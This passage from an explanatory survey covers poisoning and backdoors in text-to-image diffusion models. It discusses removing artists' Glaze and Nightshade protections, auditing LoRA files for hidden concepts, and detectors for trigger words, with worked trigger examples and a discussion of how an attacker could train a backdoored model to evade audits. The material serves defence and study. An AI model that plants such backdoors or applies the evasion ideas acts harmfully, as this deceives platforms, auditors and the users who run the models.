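### Is the person removing the perturbation a defender or an attacker?

Styborski and colleagues call their method, Safe-Zone Training, a defence, while Foerster's and Pleimling's groups call theirs attacks. A hobbyist could use any of the three to copy a living artist who had protected their work. People mostly use textual inversion on small sets of chosen pictures, so the "poison" that Safe-Zone Training overcomes will often be protection an artist deliberately added.

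Artists and other users have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, according to LightShed's project page. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists need to know they are still at risk, and that she hopes the work will lead to better protection. Her group shares LightShed's code only on request and for research. This limits casual misuse, but the image-to-image method needs no special code, so the restriction doesn't affect it.

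Glaze's makers describe it as a first step that helps artists while legal and regulatory efforts continue, and don't claim that its protection is permanent. In their reply to Hönig and colleagues, they reject the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none, and compare Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. They say that if someone breaks a version, they can improve it and artists can protect their pictures again.

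The comparison with virus scanners is imperfect because an updated scanner protects a computer from then on, while an updated Glaze can't protect copies that somebody has already downloaded. Pleimling and colleagues stress that the artist gets only one chance with each picture. Gautam Kamath, another researcher, told Scientific American that these are "not future-proof tools". Protecting a single picture can also take hours. Still, the protection helps artists by deterring the many would-be imitators who won't bother with a cleaning tool. The main danger is that artists overestimate the protection and post work they would otherwise have kept private.

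Nightshade's makers say that they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data, and that trainers can ignore opt-out lists without consequences (MediaNama, 2024). An artist who simply wants to stay out of the training set therefore benefits if a trainer detects a Nightshade picture and throws it away, even though the picture never corrupts a model. An accurate detector would make Nightshade work like an opt-out request that trainers have a reason to respect.

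This argument holds only if the trainer discards the picture. LightShed can also remove the poison, which lets the trainer use the picture against the owner's wishes. A company with 600 million pictures has little reason to repair a few thousand, especially if the repair might leave some poison behind. But someone who wants to imitate one particular artist can't use other people's pictures instead, so they have a strong reason to clean that artist's. Detection therefore helps artists who want to keep their work out of large datasets much more than those trying to stop a determined imitator.

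### Why clean pixels can still carry a false caption

All of the cleaning methods above change the image but not its caption. Ordinary dirty-label poison might pair an unaltered photograph of a statue with the caption "cat". LightShed would find no perturbation to subtract, and an image-to-image model would return much the same statue. A text-to-image model trained on the cleaned data would still learn to draw statues for "cat". A backdoor triggered by a word in the caption would survive for the same reason.

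If an attacker alters a picture of a statue so that a captioning model describes it as a cat, cleaning the picture after captioning doesn't correct the caption. Trainers who plan to use machine-written captions should therefore clean or discard suspicious pictures before captioning them. Those who keep the original captions need to check separately that each one matches its picture, even if they clean the pixels well.

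## Can an audit show which concepts a finished model has learned?

Someone who has only a finished model can't filter or clean its training data, but they can test whether the model has learned to generate a named concept, such as a particular actor. This test, called concept auditing, can expose a planted concept if the auditor guesses what the attacker wanted the model to generate.

Platforms that host LoRA files want such a test for other reasons too. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 221,304 models on Civitai, 33,804 of which targeted real people.

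### Why prompting the model isn't enough

An auditor can prompt the model for a concept and check the images, but this may miss a concept that a fine-tuned model generates only in response to a particular trigger word. Creators often choose a rare string such as "sks" as the trigger, usually with no bad intent. Yuan and colleagues examined the listings of about 100,000 LoRA files on Civitai and found that most named no trigger word.

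An auditor can search for a prompt that makes the model generate the concept. One method, PEZ, derives a prompt from sample pictures of the concept. Another, UnlearnDiff, keeps adjusting a prompt until the model's noise predictions fit the sample pictures. Both are slow because they need hundreds of rounds of adjustment. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, these methods took 16 to 34 minutes to check one model for one concept.

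The audit then needs a way to identify who appears in the generated pictures. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier that identified celebrities in real photographs with 89% accuracy, but it did much worse on synthetic pictures. Combined with UnlearnDiff, it reported the celebrity in about three quarters of the cases where the model hadn't been fine-tuned on that person. The researchers attribute this to the difference between photographs and generated pictures. UnlearnDiff's search may also contribute, because Stable Diffusion could already draw many celebrities before fine-tuning.

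### How PAIA compares a model with its base

In Yuan and colleagues' own method, Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA), the auditor supplies about ten sample pictures of the concept, adds noise to them and measures how well the model predicts that noise. The prompt can be a machine-written caption, and the auditor doesn't need to search for the right one or generate any pictures.

A rough caption is good enough because the prompt loses influence as the picture takes shape. If $S_i$ holds the attention weights for image region $i$, then the region's response to small changes in the attention scores depends on

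$$\text{diag}(S_i)-S_iS_i^{\top}.$$

For a token with weight $s$, the diagonal entry is $s(1-s)$. That is 0.25 when $s=0.5$ but only about 0.01 when $s=0.99$, so a region that attends almost entirely to one token barely responds to the others.

Yuan and colleagues found that late in image generation, nearly all the attention goes to the marker at the start of the text. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the marker has the same vector in every prompt. A region of the image that attends only to the marker therefore gets the same information from every prompt. The concentration of attention is an empirical finding, and the researchers' theorem proves only that the prompt's influence has an upper limit.

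PAIA then compares the fine-tuned model $\theta'$ with its base model $\theta$ on the sample pictures. The calibrated error at noise level $t$ is

$$C_t=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2\right],$$

where $c$ is the encoded prompt and the average runs over the sample pictures. If fine-tuning taught the model this concept, the fine-tuned model should predict the noise better than the base model does, and $C_t$ should be lower than it is for unrelated concepts.

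The base model is needed because some pictures are easier to denoise than others. Here is a made-up example:

| Picture | Base model's error | Fine-tuned model's error | Calibrated error | Relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor, plain background | 0.100 | 0.080 | −0.020 | −20% |
| The actor, in a crowd | 0.300 | 0.240 | −0.060 | −20% |
| A stranger, plain background | 0.100 | 0.101 | +0.001 | +1% |

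The fine-tuned model's error is lower for the stranger (0.101) than for the actor in a crowd (0.240), which wrongly suggests that the model has learned the stranger better. Subtracting the base model's error corrects this.

The calibrated error separates learned concepts from unrelated ones best in the early steps of image generation, when noise is heavy and the picture's content is being determined. But the prompt also matters most in those steps. As a compromise, PAIA uses the fine-tuned model with the base model's cross-attention layers for the early half of the steps, and the complete fine-tuned model for the late half. Swapping the layers reduces the effect of an inaccurate prompt, while the other fine-tuned layers still carry evidence of the concept.

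Finally, PAIA tests whether the errors are low enough to indicate that the model has learned the concept. It calculates the errors for 100 or more pictures of concepts that the model presumably can't draw, and trains an Isolation Forest, an outlier detector, on them. If the errors for the sample pictures are outliers compared with these, PAIA classifies the concept as learned. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of detector. On celebrities, a nearest-neighbour method was almost as accurate as the Isolation Forest (89% against 92%), but one based on Gaussian distributions was only 53% accurate, little better than guessing.

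### How well does it work?

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned 320 models from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw celebrities or cartoon characters. The table covers models that had each learned one celebrity. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall (the share of learned concepts that the audit finds), assuming equal numbers of learned and unlearned concepts.

| Source of the prompt | Judge | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Time |
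|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written caption | Classifier | 53% | 6% | 0% | 75 s |
| Machine-written caption | CLIP | 57% | 32% | 18% | 76 s |
| UnlearnDiff | Classifier | 58% | 92% | 76% | 2,010 s |
| UnlearnDiff | CLIP | 51% | 98% | 96% | 1,560 s |
| PEZ | Classifier | 75% | 76% | 26% | 1,162 s |
| PEZ | CLIP | 59% | 80% | 62% | 933 s |
| PAIA | Isolation Forest | 92% | 94% | 10% | 54 or 483 s |

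PAIA takes 483 seconds for the first concept it checks in a model, because it also processes the unrelated pictures. Each further concept takes 54 seconds. The researchers' claim that PAIA is 18 to 40 times faster than existing methods uses the 54-second figure. For a single concept, it is about two to four times faster than the prompt searches.

PAIA was also 92% accurate on cartoon characters, compared with 79% for the best alternative. Teaching a model two or three concepts instead of one made little difference.

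The researchers then tested 690 LoRA files from Civitai, covering celebrities, cartoons, video games and films. Accuracy ranged from 93% to 97%. Based on the published percentages, PAIA found the right concept in 657 files and wrongly reported a different one in 39. Many of the mistakes involved closely related concepts, such as two characters from Star Wars.

With a false positive rate of about 6%, PAIA is good enough for checking one suspicion about one file but much less useful for screening. If a platform checked every upload against 1,000 forbidden concepts, an innocent file would set off nearly 60 false alarms, and at 54 seconds per concept the check would take about 15 hours. A platform would do better to use PAIA on files that somebody has already reported.

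### Misleading triggers and deliberate evasion

Yuan and colleagues also trained models with trigger words unrelated to the concept, to imitate a simple backdoor. PAIA did slightly better on the celebrity models trained this way, with 94% accuracy and 100% recall. The researchers suggest that models memorise a concept more strongly when its trigger is unusual.

This is a weak test of hidden behaviour, though. The simplest audit in the table, which uses a machine-written caption and a classifier, found 60% of the celebrities in these models, up from 6% with normal triggers. Its captions presumably didn't contain the odd trigger words, so the models often drew the celebrity without the trigger, which a well-made backdoor wouldn't do.

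Yuan and colleagues designed PAIA for models whose creators aren't hiding anything, and they leave testing against deliberate evasion to later work. An attacker who controls the weights could train a model to behave like its base model whenever the trigger is absent. Because PAIA runs without the trigger, its calibrated errors might then look normal. Using the late steps wouldn't necessarily help, because although the prompt's influence fades by then in ordinary models, an attacker can train against that fading.

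Swapping the cross-attention layers creates another weakness. If a LoRA file changes only those layers, restoring the base model's versions undoes all the fine-tuning, so the calibrated error for the early steps is exactly zero. The verdict then depends on the late steps, which are worse at separating concepts. The swap also has no direct equivalent in models without separate cross-attention layers, such as FLUX.

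### Finding a concept nobody has named

To use PAIA, an auditor has to name the concept and have both sample pictures of it and the base model, so the method won't find a concept that nobody suspects. An auditor also generally can't lawfully collect or generate sample images of child sexual abuse. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes an audit for this case that examines a LoRA file's weights without running the model.

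Qiu and colleagues try to discover the concept without being told what to look for. Their method, SCOPE, examines the correction $\Delta W=BA$ that a LoRA file makes to each weight matrix. The correction responds strongly to inputs that point in a few directions $v_j$ and ignores inputs at right angles to all of them. For an input vector $h$, the size of the response is

$$\lVert\Delta W h\rVert^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,(v_j^{\top}h)^2,$$

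where $\sigma_j$ is the strength of direction $j$. Suppose there are two directions, with strengths 3 and 1. A word whose vector has products of 0.8 and 0.1 with them gets a response of 9 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.01 = 5.77. A word with products of 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.10. The file's creator probably trained it on something close to the first word.

SCOPE scores words and phrases by a simplified version of this alignment, which can be computed without generating images, and repeatedly recombines the best ones into new prompts. It then generates images for a shortlist of these prompts with both the base model and the fine-tuned one. It discards prompts for which the fine-tuned model's images vary more than the base model's. From the rest, it picks a prompt whose images from the fine-tuned model resemble those from other shortlisted prompts but differ from the base model's. For a file trained on the video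 game character Chun-Li, the chosen prompt contained the string "chunli".

Qiu and colleagues measured how far the resulting pictures were from the true concept, with 0 meaning that the CLIP vectors point in the same direction. SCOPE averaged 0.114, against 0.383 for the best competing method that also had no information about the concept. PEZ, which had sample pictures, averaged 0.183.

They also retested PAIA, asking it about one concept that each file contained and one that it didn't. PAIA was right 95.1% of the time, and all its mistakes were false alarms. SCOPE was right 98.0% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a test of 51 files, in which PAIA would have made five mistakes in 102 decisions and SCOPE two. That gap is too small to rank them, but the test is useful independent confirmation of PAIA's accuracy.

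SCOPE is of limited use against poisoning because it identifies only the main thing a file was trained to draw. If an attacker hid a backdoor in a file that openly teaches a watercolour style, SCOPE would correctly report the style but reveal nothing about the backdoor.

*TokenScanner* (2026) describes an audit for backdoors in LoRA files. The audit scans every token in the model's vocabulary, then returns a verdict and a list of possible triggers. Earlier audits of whole models mostly looked for triggers hidden in the starting noise, not in the prompt. A suspicious token isn't proof of a backdoor. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same point about noise triggers, and adds a check that compares pictures generated with and without the suspected trigger. Other audits are narrower. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*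 (2026), for example, tests whether an edited model can still draw a concept that somebody tried to erase.

### Poisoned models that give themselves away

Some poison shows up in a model's ordinary output, so an auditor may find it without knowing what the attacker wanted. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*. They stamped a small black-and-white square on some pictures of other things, such as churches and golf balls, and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". The real pictures of garbage trucks had no square. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the mixture and used it to generate 1,000 pictures of garbage trucks.

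With 10% of the other pictures poisoned, 54% of the generated images had the square but no garbage truck. Another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the square on it, a combination that never occurred in training. Only about 26% were normal. The FID score for other prompts didn't reveal the poisoning, as it was 22.88, compared with 22.91 for a clean model.

Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. (By "trigger" they mean the mark in the picture, not a word in the prompt.) The square appeared in 73.4% of the results, which sounds like a huge increase on 10%. But the fairer comparison is with the share of pictures captioned "garbage truck" that had the square. If $p$ is the poisoned share of the other pictures, $N_o$ the number of those pictures and $N_t$ the number of real trucks, that share is

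$$\frac{pN_o}{pN_o+N_t}.$$

With ten classes of roughly equal size, $p=0.1$ gives 0.9 marked pictures for every real truck, so marked pictures make up 47% of the two combined. The table includes the same comparison for a second dataset, Caltech15, where the target was binoculars.

| Dataset | Other pictures poisoned | Marked share of the target caption's training pictures | Marked share of generated pictures |
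|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 50% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 73% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 90% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 94% |

The amplification is therefore real but smaller than the headline figure suggests. Guidance probably accounts for part of it, since Pan and colleagues found that stronger guidance increased the amplification.

By contrast, when only 1% of the other pictures were poisoned, most of the marked results did show a garbage truck. An auditor could find these by looking for a repeated mark, but would miss them by checking only whether each picture matches its prompt.

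Detectors can also use the amplification. Pan and colleagues ran three detectors built for image classifiers on the training pictures, then on pictures generated by the poisoned model. AUROC was higher on the generated pictures in all 54 comparisons, although the gain ranged from 0.001 to 0.252. In one of the better cases, the STRIP detector improved from 0.873 to 0.990. However, the detectors relied on a classifier trained on the poisoned dataset, and someone who has only downloaded the model can't train one. They can still generate pictures and look for marks by eye.

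This kind of audit works only if the poison has a visible mark and the auditor tries the affected prompt. When Pan and colleagues changed the captions without adding a mark, the model still drew the wrong things, but an auditor would have had no mark to look for. Nightshade's poisoned images have no visible mark either.

### Damage to words the attacker didn't choose

Even a backdoor with a rare trigger can affect ordinary prompts. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) used Struppek and colleagues' attack to plant a backdoor in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The trigger was supposed to turn pictures black and white, but the altered model also got worse at producing black-and-white pictures when users asked for them without the trigger. For example, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" produced a cat in colour.

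Chen and Zhu measured how far the attack had moved each prompt's vector:

$$\text{drift}(x)=1-\cos\left(f_{\text{clean}}(x),f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the text encoder, and a drift of 0 means that the vector still points the same way. The comparison used 120 prompts that asked for black and white in ordinary words and 120 neutral ones. The average drift was 9.4 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor for blurry pictures and only 1.5 for one for dogs.

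The attacker's attempt at stealth probably causes this. The part of the loss that protects clean prompts uses captions of all kinds, and few of them mention black and white. The encoder can therefore distort the region around the target considerably without increasing that part of the loss much.

A standard quality check misses the damage for a similar reason. Suppose 1% of the test captions ask for black and white, and the CLIP score for each of them falls by 0.10. The average across all captions then falls by only 0.001. In Chen and Zhu's tests, the score for black-and-white prompts fell by as much as 0.10, or about a third, while the scores for neutral prompts hardly changed.

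The evidence is much weaker for objects. The dog backdoor made no significant difference to CLIP scores for dog prompts ($p=0.83$). At the fifth percentile, scores fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for unrelated prompts, which is only weak support for Chen and Zhu's argument that the worst-affected prompts still suffered serious failures.

The amount of drift also depends on the type of attack. A backdoor that changed only one token's vector in the text encoder caused almost no drift. A poisoning experiment based on Nightshade caused some drift, but it used 100 openly mislabelled pictures of pets instead of Nightshade's hidden pixel changes. Chen and Zhu didn't study backdoors in the denoising network, which might leave the text encoder unchanged.

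Where drift does occur, it could help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. Scoring a prompt takes one pass through each encoder and doesn't require generating an image, so an auditor could test thousands of ordinary phrases and look for a cluster that had moved. Chen and Zhu didn't try this, and they chose their prompts knowing the target. They also point out that disabling the trigger wouldn't necessarily repair the drift, because doing so changes how the encoder treats one word and doesn't move the other prompts back.

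The test needs a clean encoder for comparison, which is easy to get for Stable Diffusion because its encoder is public. If an uploader claims not to have changed the encoder, the auditor can check that the two files are identical. Drift scores are useful when the uploader admits to fine-tuning it, but then some drift is normal. Chen and Zhu's harmless comparison was an encoder fine-tuned on general captions. An honest photographer who fine-tuned one on black-and-white portraits might shift the encodings of the same phrases as the attacker did, and nobody has measured how often the test would wrongly flag such an encoder.

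## How can a hidden trigger in a prompt be recognised?

Even if an audit misses a backdoor, it activates only when its trigger appears in a prompt, so anyone who runs a model can screen each prompt and refuse or reword the suspicious ones. Users may not know that their prompt contains a trigger, especially if they copied the prompt from a website or the trigger is an ordinary word.

Researchers have tested most screening methods on the same few attacks. BadT2I is the multimodal poisoning attack from 2023.

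| Attack | Example trigger | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | A look-alike letter | Replaces the whole picture or changes its style |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte" | Replaces the whole picture |
| BadT2I | An invisible zero-width space | Adds a patch or changes an object |
| Personalisation | "beautiful car" | Shows a dog instead of a car |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | Shows a zebra instead of a cat |

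*Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (2025) divides backdoor attacks into two types. A universal backdoor, such as VillanDiffusion, overrides the rest of the prompt. A class-specific backdoor, such as EvilEdit, changes one kind of object, and the model still follows the other words. The first detectors looked for signs of an override, so they do badly on class-specific backdoors.

### Attention maps that look alike

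The words of a clean prompt normally have distinct cross-attention maps. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a trigger can make the maps of all the words look alike, an effect they call assimilation. They suggest that a trigger can only force a particular picture by suppressing the other words.

Their simpler test measures how much the maps differ from one another. It averages each token's map over the 50 steps of image generation to get $M_i$, then averages those maps to get $\bar M$. With $L$ tokens, the score is

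$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M_i-\bar M\rVert_F,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score below 2.5 means that the maps are suspiciously similar.

In a made-up example, adding "latte" to the end of the prompt "a dog on grass beside a fence" makes the model draw a fixed picture of a cat. Each map in the example has only three regions (left, middle and right), and only the main words count.

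| | Map without "latte" | Map with "latte" |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 6, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 1 |
| grass | 0, 6, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| fence | 0, 0, 6 | 1, 5, 0 |
| latte | – | 1, 4, 1 |
| Average map | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 4, 1 |
| $F$ | 4.90 | 0.71 |

Without the trigger, each word affects a different region of the image. The trigger concentrates every word's attention map in the middle, where the cat appears, so T2IShield flags the prompt.

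The second test also looks at how the maps differ. It compresses each map to 20 numbers, $s_i$, and computes their covariance matrix, which records how those numbers vary together from token to token:

$$C_{ab}=\frac{\sum_i (s_{ia}-\bar s_a)(s_{ib}-\bar s_b)}{L-1}$$

Here $s_{ia}$ is the $a$-th of the 20 numbers for token $i$, and $\bar s_a$ is the average of that number over all the tokens. The test then takes the matrix logarithm of $C$ so that an ordinary linear classifier can work with the result. The classifier learns from examples which combination of entries best separates triggered prompts from clean ones.

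Wang and colleagues tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using triggers that didn't appear in the training examples. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one score, $2PR/(P+R)$. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts.

| Attack | Test | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
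| Rickrolling | Frobenius | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% | 8% |
| Rickrolling | Covariance | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion | Frobenius | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% | 49% |
| VillanDiffusion | Covariance | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% | 23% |

The covariance test has an average F1 of 88.9%, but it flags 23% of innocent prompts, which is too many for a service to refuse. Its performance also depends on its training examples. Training it on VillanDiffusion alone lowered its F1 on Rickrolling from 90.8% to 79.7%.

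T2IShield runs a binary search on flagged prompts to locate the trigger and clear some of the false alarms. It splits the prompt in half, generates a picture from the first half and uses CLIP to compare it with the original picture. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the search continues in that half. Otherwise, it tries the second half. If neither half reproduces the picture, T2IShield treats the prompt as a false alarm.

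For "a dog on grass beside a fence latte", the search would go like this:

1. "a dog on grass" gives a dog, so the search tries "beside a fence latte", which gives the cat.
2. "beside a" doesn't give the cat, but "fence latte" does.
3. "fence" gives a fence and "latte" gives the cat, so "latte" is the trigger.

With a similarity threshold of 0.85, the search achieved an F1 of 86.4% on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts. But it works only if half a prompt can reproduce the whole picture. It fails if the trigger is a pair of words that the search separates, or if the backdoor changes only one object and the rest of the picture depends on the missing words.

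T2IShield needs access to the model's weights to read the attention maps. Detection adds at most 0.036 seconds to the 14 seconds it takes to generate an image. Locating the trigger takes another 39 seconds on average, but is only necessary for flagged prompts.

### How attention changes over time

*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, uses a signal that doesn't require all the maps to look alike. It tracks the attention map of the end-of-text marker, whose vector summarises the whole prompt. During the early steps, this map usually changes faster than the other tokens' maps if the prompt is clean, but tends to change more slowly if the prompt contains a trigger. The researchers suggest that attention normally moves quickly from the summary to the important words, and that a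 backdoor slows this down.

The simpler version of the method measures the change in token $i$'s map between steps $j$ and $j+1$:

$$\Delta_i^j=\lVert M_i^{j+1}-M_i^j\rVert_F$$

The method subtracts the average change for the other tokens from the marker's change, then adds up the differences over a few early steps. It treats a total below a small threshold as suspicious.

The second version allows for the influence of the maps on one another. It represents each token by a single number and puts these numbers in a vector $x$, which evolves according to

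$$\dot x=\Gamma x+cAx.$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ makes each number decay, $A$ pulls numbers together when their tokens' maps are similar, and $c$ sets the strength of that pull. The method then compares the marker's number with the others, as before. Wang and colleagues prove that the numbers settle over time, but the proof doesn't show that the numbers separate clean prompts from triggered ones. The extra mathematics improved average AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.88.

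Those averages cover five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The second version was nearly perfect on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, but its AUROC fell to 0.80 on EvilEdit and 0.61 on BadT2I. It reached 0.98 on IBA, an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger and was designed to evade earlier detectors. For example, "The child at table drew on big paper" activates IBA's backdoor, but "The child drew on big paper at table" does not.

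The paper also reports a much larger advantage in F1, with an average of 79.5% against 41.5% for T2IShield's Frobenius test. This exaggerates the difference between the signals, because the researchers set the new method's threshold using other backdoors made with the same five attacks but kept the Frobenius test's original threshold of 2.5. On IBA, the Frobenius test had an F1 of 0.7% but an AUROC of 0.94, so it ranked the prompts well and would have caught many more triggers with a different threshold. Its average AUROC was 0.80, only 0.08 below the new method's.

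Half of the test prompts contained triggers, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 66.7%. The new method scored only 60.5% on BadT2I and 66.7% on IBA despite the high AUROC.

The method is fast because it needs only the first five or six of the 50 steps. It took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with about 3.2 seconds to generate an image on the same graphics card. With a Rickrolling encoder, a detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked on version 1.5 and on Realistic Vision, a heavily fine-tuned model. Long prompts made detection easier, possibly because the trigger has to influence more words. All of these models have separate cross-attention layers, so the tests don't show whether the signal exists in FLUX, which doesn't have them.

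More recent work still uses cross-attention. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), for example, detects triggers by scaling it.

### Does each object word keep its meaning?

GrainPS, the detector from *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, tests for the damage that class-specific backdoors cause. In EvilEdit, one such attack, the trigger phrase "beautiful cat" has fairly normal attention maps and the words about the background still work, but the phrase now guides the model towards a zebra.

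GrainPS divides the prompt into core words, which name objects, and modifiers, which are all other words. It pairs each modifier with a core word, then passes the pair and the core word alone through the cross-attention layers' key and value projections, which carry the text's meaning to the image. In a clean model, "beautiful cat" should give a result close to "cat". If "beautiful" activates a backdoor, the two results will be much less similar.

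Some harmless modifiers also change an object's meaning. A "toy car" is much smaller than a car, and a "hot dog" isn't a dog. GrainPS therefore calibrates the similarities and flags a modifier only if enough of its pairings score below a threshold. This identifies the trigger as well as the prompt that contains it, without the extra images that T2IShield's search requires.

The detector needs access to the model's weights but no training. The keys and values depend only on the text, so the comparison can run before image generation and should take little time. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* tests it on four attacks and reports better results than existing detectors on both universal and class-specific backdoors.

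The core-and-modifier approach assumes that the trigger distorts the projections of object words. A backdoor that adds a small patch to the picture could leave the meaning of "cat" unchanged, and one planted elsewhere in the denoising network might not affect the keys and values. The approach also has no obvious way to represent a trigger like IBA's, where the order of the words matters more than any single modifier.

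### Images that stay suspiciously similar

T2IShield, Dynamic Attention Analysis and GrainPS can't be used by someone who can only send prompts to a model and receive images. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector designed for this situation. It adds random phrases to the prompt, generates an image from each version and measures how similar the images are. The added phrases should noticeably change the image if the prompt is clean, but a universal backdoor should keep producing much the same image.

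UFID passes the images through an encoder such as CLIP and calculates the similarity $s_{ij}$ of each pair. For $n$ images, the score is

$$D=\frac{\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}}{n(n-1)}.$$

The denominator is twice the number of pairs, so a set of identical images scores 0.5. UFID flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using a few known samples.

For the earlier prompt "a dog on grass beside a fence", UFID generates one image from the prompt unchanged and three more with "Iron Man", "kitchen dish washer" or "snowy mountain" added. Without "latte" in the prompt, the additions change the picture a good deal. If the six pairs of images have similarities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 3.0/12 = 0.25. With "latte", all four images show nearly the same cat. If each pair has a similarity of 0.95, the score is 5.7/12 = 0.475. A threshold of 0.4 would separate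 the two prompts.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Guan and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.89. It was highest for VillanDiffusion, at 0.94 to 0.96, and lowest for personalisation backdoors, at 0.81 to 0.82. Their mathematical argument for the method concerns models that start from random noise without a text prompt. They also assume that clean images vary more than triggered ones, which is much of what a defender would want to prove.

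UFID also misses some triggers because of that assumption. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when the attacker's target images are as varied as clean ones, as with BadT2I. For example, if "beautiful cat" produces a zebra, adding "snowy mountain" to the prompt can still change the scene around the zebra.

UFID requires a lot of computation because a service has to generate about four images for every one it delivers. Guan and colleagues describe the slowdown as slight, but in a later comparison UFID took 33 seconds per prompt, while T2IShield, which generates a single image, took 7.4 seconds. Generating the four images in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the computation.

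### Which word changes the network most?

In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) describe NaviT2I, a detector that removes one word at a time from the prompt and measures how much the activity inside the denoising network changes. They found that removing a trigger usually changes this activity far more than removing an ordinary word, even if the backdoor affects only part of the picture.

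The difference is greatest at the start of image generation, when the prompt has the most influence. In one experiment, the researchers switched between a triggered prompt and a clean one partway through generation. The final picture matched the prompt used in the early steps, even when the other prompt guided more steps. NaviT2I therefore runs only the first step for each version of the prompt.

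The detector replaces each token in turn with blank padding, skipping common words such as "a" and "the". If $c$ is the original prompt and $c_k$ the version without token $k$, the change in the network is

$$\delta(c,c_k)=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{N_\ell}\lVert A_\ell(c)-A_\ell(c_k)\rVert_1.$$

Here $A_\ell$ holds the outputs of layer $\ell$, and $N_\ell$ is the number of those outputs. The norm adds up the absolute differences. In convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of the image, NaviT2I first averages the outputs over the image.

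Removing "dog" naturally changes a picture more than removing "small". To allow for this, NaviT2I divides the change by the distance between the two prompts' text vectors:

$$V_k=\frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{\lVert\tau(c)-\tau(c_k)\rVert_2}$$

It then divides the largest $V_k$ by the average of the values outside the top quarter. If four tokens have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0, the prompt scores 4.0. If the last value is 1.4 instead, it scores 1.4. The defender sets the threshold using clean prompts, so they don't need examples of any attack.

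Zhai and colleagues tested eight backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 1,000 prompts for each, half of which contained the trigger. The table gives AUROC scores, and those for T2IShield are from its covariance test.

| Backdoor | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole picture | 0.941 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| Rickrolling, style | 0.802 | 0.691 | 0.998 |
| VillanDiffusion, one-token trigger | 0.926 | 0.957 | 0.989 |
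| VillanDiffusion, two-token trigger | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 0.621 | 0.476 | 0.970 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 0.707 | 0.624 | 0.897 |
| Personalisation | 0.685 | 0.640 | 0.998 |
| EvilEdit | 0.578 | 0.427 | 0.855 |
| Average | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.963 |

The older detectors did best on backdoors that replace the whole picture, which supports the distinction between universal and class-specific attacks. But UFID's results vary a lot between papers. On Rickrolling backdoors that replace the whole picture, Guan and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.90 for UFID, compared with 0.73 here. In the tests of Dynamic Attention Analysis, UFID reached 0.98 on Rickrolling with 15 variations of each prompt. A developer should therefore test UFID with their own prompts and settings before relying on these figures.

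NaviT2I's weakest results were on EvilEdit and the sentence trigger "I like this photo". The detector looks for one token with an unusually large effect, so it should be least effective against triggers whose effect is spread over many words. The sentence trigger was also less precise for the attacker, because 7% of clean prompts activated the backdoor. A trigger based on a biblical writing style had an attack success rate of only 28.5%.

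Zhai and colleagues also tested detection on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which lacks the separate cross-attention maps that T2IShield uses. They planted Rickrolling backdoors and found that NaviT2I's AUROC was still 0.999 for those that replace the whole picture, but only 0.828 for those that change the style. UFID did little better than chance on either kind, because small changes to the prompt altered this model's images considerably even when the trigger was present. This is evidence that NaviT2I works on newer designs, but only for backdoors planted in the text encoder.

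### Rewording the prompt so that the trigger breaks

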